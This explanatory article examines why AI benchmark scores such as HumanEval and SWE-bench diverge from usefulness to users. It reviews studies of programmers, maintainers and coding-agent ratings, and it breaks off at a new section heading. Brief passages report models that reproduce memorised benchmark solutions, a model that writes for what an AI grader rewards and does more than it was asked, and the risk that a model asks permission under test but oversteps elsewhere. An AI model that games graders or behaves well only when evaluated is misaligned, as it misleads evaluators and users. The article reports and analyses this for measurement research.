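# Benchmark scores and usefulness to users: why optimising a measurable proxy can miss what people want

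## What benchmark scores measure and what usefulness means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run their models on benchmarks to see whether a new version improves on the old one, to compare themselves with rivals, and to advertise. Most benchmark scores are offline metrics, meaning a program computes them from a model's outputs without involving users. Whether a higher-scoring model serves users better is an open empirical question. It includes separate questions about whether users rate the model higher and whether they produce better work with it.

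Whether scores reflect usefulness matters more when developers also train models to improve automatically computed scores. A score that tracked usefulness well before anyone optimised for it can stop doing so afterwards, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. To judge how closely scores track usefulness, one first needs to know how a score is produced and what usefulness could mean.

### From an output to a score

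Coding gives the clearest example because a computer can run the answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. For each problem, the model receives a function's name, its inputs and a short description of what it should do, and writes the rest. In one problem, the function must add the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12.

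A program then checks the function on several inputs whose correct outputs are known. Each check is a unit test, and HumanEval has an average of 7.7 per problem. A function must pass every test to count as a solution, with no partial credit.

The headline number is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt. Since a model's output varies from run to run, Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for each problem and counted how many passed. If *c* of *n* samples pass, the chance that a single sample passes is *c*/*n*. For *k* attempts the formula is

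$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the probability that *k* samples, drawn at random from the *n*, all fail. On a problem where 20 of 200 samples pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%.

Codex, the OpenAI model that the paper describes, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The larger number overstates how useful the model is to a programmer who gets a single suggestion in an editor, because that programmer has no unit tests for picking a correct sample out of the hundred. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing among a hundred samples from a further-trained version of Codex by the model's average confidence. The chosen samples solved 44.5% of the problems, whereas choosing with the tests would have solved 77.5%.

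Unit tests improved on earlier scores, which compared a program's text with that of a reference solution. Two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues computed one such score, BLEU, for Codex's samples and found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. Programmers also rely on unit tests when deciding whether to accept new code, so pass@1 is connected to how people judge software.

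### Five things called usefulness

People mean at least five different things when they call a model useful, and passing the tests is one of them. Researchers record each in a different way.

| Sense | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| A correct output | Whether the output passes a check, such as a set of unit tests |
| A preferred output | Which of two outputs or models a user chooses (a preference) |
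| A satisfied user | The score a user gives an interaction, such as one to five stars (a satisfaction rating) |
| A user who believes the model helped | How much the user thinks the model helps with the task (perceived usefulness) |
| A user whose results improved | The change in time, errors or finished work that the model causes (measured benefit) |

An invented example shows how a benchmark score can differ from usefulness to the user. The manager of a garden centre has to post one catalogue to each customer. The customer list comes from two old systems and is full of duplicates, so the manager asks two models for a Python function that removes duplicates by matching e-mail addresses. Model A's function has no comments or explanation, but it passes every unit test for the task. Model B's function has comments and comes with a friendly explanation, but it sorts the customers alphabetically,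 and one test expects them in their original order. A benchmark would count only Model A's function as correct.

The manager picks B because its explanation makes sense. B's code runs at once and shortens the list, so the manager gives B five stars and, when asked that afternoon, estimates that it saved an hour. But several firms have branches that share one e-mail address, and the code has removed all but one branch of each, so the others get no catalogue. Customers who changed their address between the two systems get two. Fixing this takes the whole next morning, longer than going through the list by hand would have taken, so the measured benefit is negative. Model A's function would have caused the same problems while passing all its tests.

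Suppose a third model had asked whether any of these customers share an e-mail address. That question would have saved the mailing, but the reply would fail a benchmark like HumanEval because it contains no function, and a manager in a hurry might give it three stars.

The measures disagree because the unit tests check the request as written, which was not quite what the manager needed, and the choice and star rating come before the consequences are known. Only the measured benefit accounts for the consequences, but it is the hardest of the five to obtain because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model. Real users' ratings and test scores also diverge, though less neatly than in a made-up example.

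Perceived usefulness has the longest research history of the terms in the table. Fred Davis, an information systems researcher, defined it in 1989 as the strength of a person's belief that "using a particular system would enhance his or her job performance". He wanted to predict whether people in organisations would take up new software. *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023) reviews the resulting theory, in which beliefs about usefulness and ease of use shape the intention to use a system, and that intention shapes use. Perceived usefulness was the strongest predictor of intention. Davis validated his questionnaire by comparing people's answers with how much they reported using a system. This comparison is good evidence that belief drives use, but it doesn't test whether the belief is correct. A mistaken belief in a tool's usefulness can keep people using it just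 as a correct one can.

### Proxies, targets and construct validity

The target is what the people setting an objective want more of. A proxy is a measurable quantity they use in its place. For the garden centre, the target was a correct mailing, and the unit tests, the five-star rating and the manager's estimate of an hour saved were all proxies for it. User ratings, like test scores, are evidence about value and can be wrong.

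A good proxy has high construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test traits such as personality that nobody can check directly. Construct validity depends on the claim as much as on the test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but treating the same score as evidence of "logical reasoning" requires much more support.

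Their paper is the largest review of the subject so far. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, then used keywords, automatic screening and manual review to select 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, what tasks were used to represent it, how the answers were scored, and what its makers claimed based on the results.

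Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in the rest a reader could not easily tell a real difference between two models from noise. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. Bean and colleagues had most articles coded by one main reviewer, and agreement on the 46 that two people coded was moderate. Their sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most quoted. The percentages are therefore approximate and describe academic practice.

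A review of this kind can show that authors did not argue for their benchmarks' validity, but not what those benchmarks measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined this directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less. Instead, rankings agreed about as well across the two labels as within them. The tests may not isolate the abilities they name, or a general ability may raise all the scores together, an effect that Desai and colleagues acknowledge they did not remove from the analysis. In either case, someone choosing a model who already has its "knowledge" score learns little more from its "reasoning" score.

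The scoring method also mattered, since benchmarks on which another language model grades free-form answers resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. In a typical BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

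### Bad measurement and the wrong task

A benchmark can measure its task badly, so that correct answers fail or wrong answers pass. Better tests fix that problem, but they don't help when a benchmark accurately measures the wrong task for the person reading the score.

Bad measurement is easy to find in coding benchmarks. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an extended version of HumanEval with many more tests per problem. Almost every model scored lower on it, with pass@1 falling by as much as 19.3%, because some of the models' solutions failed on inputs that the few original tests did not cover.

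SWE-bench, a harder benchmark from 2023, gives the model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before the repair. The model must change the code, and hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then quoted scores on it in nearly every major model release.

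SWE-bench Verified still had serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve reliably. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found material problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`. The model has no way of knowing that it must use that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered extra features that the description left out.

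OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because models failed them, so the rate of faulty tasks among them does not carry over to the other 362. But the faulty tasks still make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score around 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

Models could also pass the faulty tasks by recalling answers they had seen in training, and to that extent the score measured memory. The presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in training data is called contamination, and SWE-bench is exposed to it because the projects it draws on are public. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task in some cases, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash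 did so from a task's identification number alone.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and a panel of engineers flagged 34.1%. This time some of the faults helped the models, as the engineers found that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that accepted incomplete repairs. In roughly another quarter, the faults could easily cause a correct solution to fail. Since the top score was above 80%, some passes must have come on those tasks, whether through luck, a good guess at the project's habits, or sight of the original repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular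 AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so independent checks of its findings are useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the full set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure for all faults, but close to OpenAI's figure when lenient tests are excluded.

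Repairing all of these tests would make the benchmark an accurate measure of whether a model can turn a written bug report into a working change without talking to anybody. OpenAI notes that the original reports and repairs often came out of long exchanges between a project's maintainers and its contributors, but the benchmark leaves these exchanges out. A user who struggles to work out what to ask for would therefore learn little from the repaired score. The garden centre's unit tests had the same limitation, although there was nothing else wrong with them apart from the quibble about order.

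Choosing the wrong task may be the more common fault, and it is harder to spot because the results can look normal. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks constructed for the benchmark. Exam questions, a popular source of tasks, can also distort results. People who set exams that forbid calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's marks on such questions do not predict how it handles less convenient numbers.

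### What people do with the scores

The people who choose and build models seem largely aware of all this. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy about how they use benchmarks. In all three fields, people treated scores as a way to compare models or versions. They gave more weight to low scores than to high ones. A sharp drop could lead a team to look for a mistake or end a project, but a high score was not enough on its own to get a model released.

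Researchers were content with this because they could publish a method that beat the benchmark. Product and policy staff needed to know whether a model was good enough, which a ranking does not show. One engineer gave the example of models that all score between 70 and 80% on a legal benchmark. Those scores might be excellent if lawyers manage 60%, but unacceptable if the work demands 99%. Another compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health. Many participants built private tests closer to their own use, or had people try the model. The sample is small, based in the United States and mostly male, and the study relies on what people said they did. It also dates from September 2024, before the coding audits, which probably would not have raised anyone's confidence in benchmarks.

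Some of those interviewed did not use benchmarks. One technology chief knew of none that covered the data the company's customers cared about, so the company judged its models by hand. Others considered benchmarks essential. A doctoral student told Hardy and colleagues that with a benchmark "the whole community knows you measure the same thing", and that the work would be impossible otherwise. User studies rarely provide such a common measure, because they take weeks, their participants differ, and nobody can rerun them overnight on a new model. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using about 1,050 hours of time on specialised chips, and compared their results with those of an earlier project. For the models both projects had tested, the rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks but poorly on four others, where small differences in answer format mattered, so repeatability depends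 on running the test in the same way.

Benchmarks have also produced results that researchers did not welcome. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition test, set up by the American defence research agency DARPA, on which the most advanced AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. In 2012, results on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, supported neural networks, which had been out of favour, and helped to start the deep-learning boom. Both results persuaded people because every system was tested on the same tasks under the same rule. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whom the magazine interviewed, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

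## How users' ratings compare with test scores

Researchers compare test scores with users' opinions in two ways. Some show people individual outputs and check whether the ones that pass the tests are also the ones people find useful. Others let people work with the models and compare users' ratings with the models' benchmark scores. Most of this research is on coding. Test scores and user satisfaction are related, but so loosely that users can rate the higher-scoring model lower.

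### Failing code that programmers still want

Early coding assistants suggested a few lines at a time in an editor, which the programmer could accept, edit or ignore. A suggestion with a small mistake might still save some typing, but it scores zero under pass@1. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked professional programmers at a large technology company how much they would value such suggestions.

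The problems came from HumanEval, and the model-written solutions came from five models of the time, the strongest of which was a version of Codex. Each programmer worked through twelve problems. For each one, they saw the description, the unit tests and two solutions, one written by a model and one supplied with the benchmark as a correct reference. They first judged whether the two solutions did the same thing, without knowing which was which. The study's web page then revealed the model's solution, and the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how useful it would be as a starting point for solving the problem themselves. Finally, they rated how much effort it would take to fix. Nobody edited any code, so the ratings measure perceived usefulness and estimated effort.

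Forty-nine programmers took part, but Dibia and colleagues dropped three who had answered very fast and done worse than chance on the first question. This left 552 sets of ratings on 290 model outputs. They calculated correlations, where 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with effort saved, 0.87 with how accurate the programmers believed the code to be, and about 0.62 with whether the code passed the unit tests.

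The 0.94 correlation between ratings of effort and usefulness is a weaker case for measuring effort instead of correctness than it appears, because the same person gave both ratings, one straight after the other, about the same piece of code. Anyone who liked the code would probably have rated it well on both. The 0.62 correlation between test results and usefulness doesn't have this problem because it compares a person's opinion with the result of running a program. Dibia and colleagues also tried estimating effort automatically, from the similarity between the model's code and the reference solution. That estimate's correlation with usefulness was only 0.48, lower than that of the tests. The correlation for BLEU, an older text-comparison score, was 0.36.

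The tests were much better at identifying good code than bad. The programmers rated 75 of the 77 outputs that passed as at least "somewhat useful", the middle of the scale, but they also gave that rating or better to 90 (42%) of the 213 that failed. One of the failures was a function for counting even and odd digits, which broke because it did not handle minus signs. Applying Python's `abs` function to the number removes the sign and fixes the code.

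To give such near misses some credit, Dibia and colleagues combined the test result with the similarity score. Their similarity score starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's code into the reference:

$$\text{EDIT-SIM} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

PASS is 1 if the code passes every unit test and 0 if it does not. The combined metric is

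$$\text{COMBINED} = \min(1,\ \text{PASS} + \text{EDIT-SIM})$$

Suppose the reference for the digit-counting problem is 200 characters long, and the model's version is identical except that it lacks the `abs(` and the closing bracket. Five insertions would repair it, so EDIT-SIM is 1 − 5/200, or 0.975. The code fails its tests, so PASS is 0 and the combined score is 0.975. A second snippet that passes its tests but solves the problem quite differently might have an EDIT-SIM of 0.4. Its PASS is 1, so the sum is 1.4, which the formula caps at 1. Under pass@1, the two snippets would score 0 and 1.

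Because of the cap, every passing snippet scores 1, so the new metric differs from the old one only in how it ranks failing snippets. This change raised the correlation with perceived usefulness from about 0.62 to 0.70.

The metric would probably do less well on new data. Dibia and colleagues devised it after looking at these ratings and then tested it on the same ratings. They had also chosen problems to bring out disagreement between the test result and the similarity score. The two agreed on about 70% of the strongest model's outputs, so a random sample would have contained few disagreements. They therefore took a third of their problems from those where that model's code passed but looked unlike the reference, a third from those where it failed but looked similar, and only a third from those where the two measures agreed. This is a sensible way to study near misses, but it greatly overrepresents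 them. In ordinary use, programmers would probably want less than 42% of failing code, and the gain from adding similarity would probably be smaller too.

Similarity is also a poor guide to how long a repair takes. A function with `<` where it needs `<=` would score about 0.995 on a 200-character problem, but a programmer could spend an hour finding the fault. The participants could easily spot a missing character because they had a correct solution on the screen next to the model's, which programmers at work don't have.

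The models in this study are long obsolete, and HumanEval's problems take only a few lines to solve. The result still holds when a person will check and finish the model's output, because code that fails a test may take only a minute to fix.

### Passing code that maintainers reject

Unit test results can also overstate how good code is, particularly when it comes from AI agents, which are meant to deliver a finished change. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent's patch (its changes to the code) only has to pass the hidden tests. In an open-source project, it would also need approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the code and are responsible for it afterwards.

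In March 2026 researchers published a study in which project maintainers reviewed such patches. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. They did not know which patches came from a model.

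The researchers mixed in with these 47 patches by human programmers, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree with one another, and a project's standards change over the years, so even a model that perfectly imitated the original programmers would not have had every patch accepted. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate has an adjusted rate of 50%.

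Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups. Some patches did not fix the bug properly, and some fixed it but broke something else. Both are failures by the benchmark's own standard, but its tests were not thorough enough to catch them. Other patches worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench was not designed to measure code quality, but it matters to maintainers who must read and change the code for years. They made many more complaints of this kind about GPT-5's patches than about the Anthropic models' patches.

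A benchmark score can rise without much benefit to the person receiving the code. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the score went up, but the share of patches that the maintainers would accept hardly changed. Many patches went from failing the tests to passing them, although a large part of these now fell short only on quality.

Fussiness among the maintainers doesn't seem to explain the gap between the models' patches and the human ones. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and the researchers repeated the comparison, counting any patch rated more than 80% of the way there as a success. About 85% of the human patches met that lower standard, but the models' results barely improved relative to the human ones.

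A more serious limitation is that the agents had one attempt each. Human contributors can revise and resubmit a patch after getting comments, and most do. The researchers therefore did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They thought that better instructions or a round of feedback could resolve many of the complaints about style. The setting was artificial in other ways. Maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a new patch, although they knew that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. Acceptance had risen almost ten points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, the researchers found, but most of that difference disappears without GPT-5.

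The 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks, gave a rough check on the opposite mistake, where tests reject a patch that a maintainer would accept. This happened on only one task. OpenAI's audit found such faults far more often, but it covered only tasks that OpenAI's own model kept failing, and 27 tasks from three projects are too few to show how common the mistake is.

The maintainers' decisions and the study by Dibia and colleagues together suggest that an output's value depends a good deal on who has to work with it next. A programmer who plans to edit the code anyway can use a snippet that fails its unit tests, while a maintainer who expects finished work may have no use for one that passes. The test result is the same whoever receives the code, so improving the tests alone would not make the score right for both people.

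### Rating a coding agent after the work

Most people who use a coding agent ask for something, look at the result and ask again, rather than judging a single patch. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) compare models under these conditions using a method they call PULSE. They collected ratings from people who were using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work.

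The researchers varied the language model that OpenHands ran on and kept the rest of the agent the same. Each new conversation went to one of two models at random. Whenever the agent stopped working, the chat window showed a prompt to rate its performance from one to five stars. If a user rated several stages of the same session, the researchers averaged the ratings. Each comparison ran for two or three weeks. Across all their experiments, they collected more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. Users rated 1,747 of those sessions, with an average of 4.07 stars.

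Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary customer survey. In a survey, people who like a model are more likely to be using it. Here, similar people with similar tasks used each model, so a difference in average ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the models.

In the first comparison, users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 5% higher than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the second, they rated GPT-5 about 7% lower than Claude Sonnet 4. The second result is surprising because GPT-5 was newer and scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks the researchers looked at.

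Chen, Malhotra and colleagues then sorted the rated sessions into seven types of task and matched each type with a benchmark of similar work. They used SWE-bench for bug fixes in existing code, and a version of SWE-bench with information missing from the bug reports for vague requests. The table gives the differences they found, in per cent. A positive number means that the newer model did better.

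| Type of task | Claude Sonnet 4 against 3.7: ratings | Claude Sonnet 4 against 3.7: benchmark | GPT-5 against Claude Sonnet 4: ratings | GPT-5 against Claude Sonnet 4: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | +24.2 | +22.8 | +4.0 | +21.8 |
| Repairing failed automatic checks | +20.0 | −4.4 | +24.1 | +28.9 |
| Fixing bugs in existing code | +15.7 | +12.4 | +7.5 | +1.8 |
| Fixing vaguely described bugs | +14.1 | +9.7 | −6.1 | +15.8 |
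| Web research | +11.6 | 0.0 | −7.8 | +14.6 |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1 | +2.3 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6 | −5.5 | −17.9 | +19.0 |

For the two Claude models, ratings and benchmarks mostly agreed. Users rated the newer one higher on every type of task, and it scored higher on four of the seven benchmarks, the same on one and lower on two. The paper reports a correlation of 0.66 between the two columns, and recalculating it from the printed figures gives about 0.63.

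The relationship is less clear for GPT-5. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher than GPT-5 on four types of task, but GPT-5 had the higher benchmark score on three of them. The paper's abstract calls this an "anti-correlation", but the paper gives the coefficient as −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text, while the figures in the table give about +0.30. That value is no more reliable, because it is based on seven data points and changes to about −0.35 without the row for failed automatic checks, where GPT-5 did very well on both measures.

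The cases where benchmark scores and users' ratings point in opposite directions are better evidence than any of these coefficients, although some may be due to chance. The researchers required at least 35 ratings for each type of task. The margin of error was about six percentage points either way in the overall comparison, which had 150 ratings for each model, but it would be about 13 with 35 ratings for each. Most of the rating differences for GPT-5 are smaller than that. Of the three reversals, only the one for writing code from scratch is larger. GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on that benchmark, but users rated it 18% lower.

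Users rated GPT-5 higher on tasks involving failed checks, missing tests and known bugs, which all come with a fairly definite idea of what counts as finished. A new program or a vaguely described bug leaves more for the user and the agent to work out between them. If this difference explains the ratings, the benchmarks went wrong on the same kind of incomplete request as the garden centre's unit tests did. The pattern is plausible, but seven types of task are too few to establish it.

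The mix of tasks also affected the overall result. If the seven task types are weighted equally, GPT-5's rating differences average almost exactly zero, but across all sessions users rated it about 7% lower. Bug fixing and writing new programs were the most common tasks on the platform, and GPT-5 did worst at writing new programs. Benchmark makers choose how much weight to give each kind of work, and their weights may be very different from the mix of work users bring.

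The sessions themselves are harder to interpret. Users sent about 30% fewer messages to GPT-5 than to Claude Sonnet 4, and the share of sessions in which the agent uploaded the finished code to the user's repository fell from 61% to 45%. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues take this to mean that people gave up on GPT-5 sooner. But when they used a language model to check the users' messages for signs of trouble, it found fewer in the GPT-5 sessions. It flagged misunderstandings by the agent in 18% of them, against 28% for Claude, and incomplete work in 35%, against 46%. Perhaps GPT-5 made fewer such mistakes but annoyed people in some other way, such as through long waits, which can result from the high reasoning setting OpenHands used for it. Or the shorter conversations may simply have contained fewer complaints for the language model to find.

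In another experiment, a small change to OpenHands raised ratings by about 3%. For complicated jobs, the agent drew up a list of steps, showed it to the user and ticked off each step as it went. A visible plan would not raise the score on a benchmark that tests the finished code unless the plan also improved the code.

The ratings have weaknesses of their own. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and those who did were more talkative, although their sessions were otherwise mostly similar to the unrated ones. The correlation between a session's rating and whether it ended in an upload of code was only 0.12. Star ratings may therefore be a poor measure of whether users got anything done, or users may upload work they are unhappy with. The researchers read 20 sessions with low ratings and found repeated technical failures, such as missing software and tests that would not pass, so low ratings,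 at least, seem to have had concrete causes. They also used prediction-powered inference, which uses predicted ratings for the unrated sessions to make the estimates more precise. This narrowed the margins of error but did not change the models' ranking.

PULSE covers one agent and three models that have since been replaced, but it remains useful as a counterexample to the idea that higher benchmark scores mean more satisfied users. Anyone choosing between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 for OpenHands in 2025 based on benchmark scores would have picked GPT-5, and users would on average have been less satisfied with it.

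### Satisfaction with chat assistants

Outside coding, the evidence is thinner. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven chat assistants in late 2025, mostly through Reddit forums about technology. Each person gave a rating from 1 to 5 to every assistant they had used in the past six months. Claude averaged 3.80, ChatGPT and DeepSeek both averaged 3.78, Gemini and Grok about 3.5, Mistral 3.3, and Llama just under 3.

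The survey's abstract contrasts the tie at the top with "vast differences" in funding, staff and benchmark performance. The data offer little support for the conclusion, which Awan and colleagues lean towards, that higher scores no longer matter to users above a certain level. The survey did not record any benchmark scores, so it contains no direct comparison. The ratings also come from only 139 users of ChatGPT, 45 of Claude and 40 of DeepSeek. Claude's true average among people of this kind could plausibly lie anywhere from 3.5 to 4.1. PULSE found a gap of about 0.3 stars between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and a survey this small could easily have missed a gap of that size.

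Awan and colleagues acknowledge that a five-point scale makes differences even harder to see. People who were unhappy with a product have stopped using it and are not asked to rate it. Those who keep using it are usually fairly happy with it, so most answer 3, 4 or 5.

Averaging ratings across all tasks can also hide real differences. Users rated Claude above ChatGPT for technical and analytical work (4.00 to 3.65) but below it for help with communication (3.37 to 3.78). The samples are small, so these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that assistants that tie on overall satisfaction may not be interchangeable for a particular job. Users seem to have thought so too, since 82% used more than one assistant.

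The largest difference in the survey was between people whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT and people who had come to it from another. The first group gave ChatGPT 4.16 on average, and the second gave it 2.82. That gap of 1.34 points is bigger than the gap between the best- and worst-rated assistants. People may get attached to the assistant they learn on, or those who came from another may have been harder to please and already disappointed elsewhere. In either case, two people could have given the same model very different ratings, and a company could raise its average by attracting more first-time users without improving the model.

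Satisfaction with an assistant also depends on much more than the model's answers. When Awan and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to rate the importance of various reasons for choosing it, interface design scored highest at 4.06, while answer quality scored 3.55. Claude users rated answer quality above interface design. People complained most often about made-up facts, which some benchmarks do test, and next about refusals and content filters. Others mentioned usage limits and slow replies, which are part of the service and would not affect a score for correct answers. Ratings should reflect all of this if the aim is to find out which product people like, but the influence of the interface and service makes it harder to tell from them which model gives better answers.

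This and the small samples make the survey weak evidence for or against benchmarks. PULSE avoids most of these problems because it changed only the model and assigned users at random, but no comparable experiment is available for the assistants most people use.

### The leading models in November 2026

Newer models have overtaken those in all these studies. The first reports on the two strongest public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, suggest that the mismatch persists, although none of these reports is a controlled study of users.

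The most systematic user ratings come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Its staff collected tasks they regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded models' work by the standards they apply to each other's. Hong, Burnham and Bye explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that most benchmarks cover only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. Epoch's tasks require a model to find the relevant background and use the right tools, as a new employee would. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

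Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which share the lead on its index. The index may still rank models correctly. The best model on the benchmarks may well be the best at Epoch's work too, but not good enough to do it unsupervised, a problem that product teams described to Hardy and colleagues. Epoch is also a single employer with unusual work, and a firm with more routine tasks might find the same models good enough.

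Users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra are closer to what PULSE found for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises Astra as a new standard for professional work, and the model has some of the highest scores on record. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in a widely read newsletter, gathered responses from people who had tried it, and most were negative. He thinks that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that it tends to do more than it was asked to. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will mark highly, which may not be what the user had in mind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded part of this at the launch, writing that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

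These are the impressions of one well-informed writer and of people who chose to post about a new product. Annoyed users may be more likely to post, and none of these people were randomly assigned to use Astra. Still, the complaint is specific, and it fits the earlier evidence that coding models satisfy users least when a request leaves something unspecified.

A model with a high overall score can also be weak at the task a user needs. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields in which they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering, so a programmer who looked only at the ranking would choose the wrong model.

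One of the eleven fields is alignment, which here includes whether a model behaves responsibly with other people's data and accounts. Astra scored 37.6% on it and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. According to a summary that Mowshowitz quotes, much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting. Mowshowitz considers Astra badly aligned and takes the result as a sign that the measure is poor. Astra could have asked for permission in these tasks and still be badly aligned, since a model might ask in the situations that a benchmark contains and overstep in others. Users deciding whether to trust a model with their files would want to know how it behaves in situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

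The complaint about Claude Fable 5.2 is milder. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), it is not appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and the difference appears only on long, complex or difficult work. If so, ratings from ordinary use would show the two models as about equal, even though Fable is more capable. Those ratings would accurately reflect what most users gain from the upgrade, but they would mislead anyone with a hard problem. Benchmark scores would instead mislead people whose tasks the older model already handles, by suggesting that they would see an improvement.

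The remaining faults may also be getting harder for users to put into words. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a business-school professor who writes about AI at work, describes using Fable 5.2 before its release. He calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but he still found important areas in which it fell well behind people. These weaknesses no longer came down to simple errors or invented facts, and he had trouble saying what they were. Users are less likely to lower a model's rating for a weakness that an experienced tester struggles to describe than for an invented fact, which they can look up.

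## What people get done with higher-scoring models

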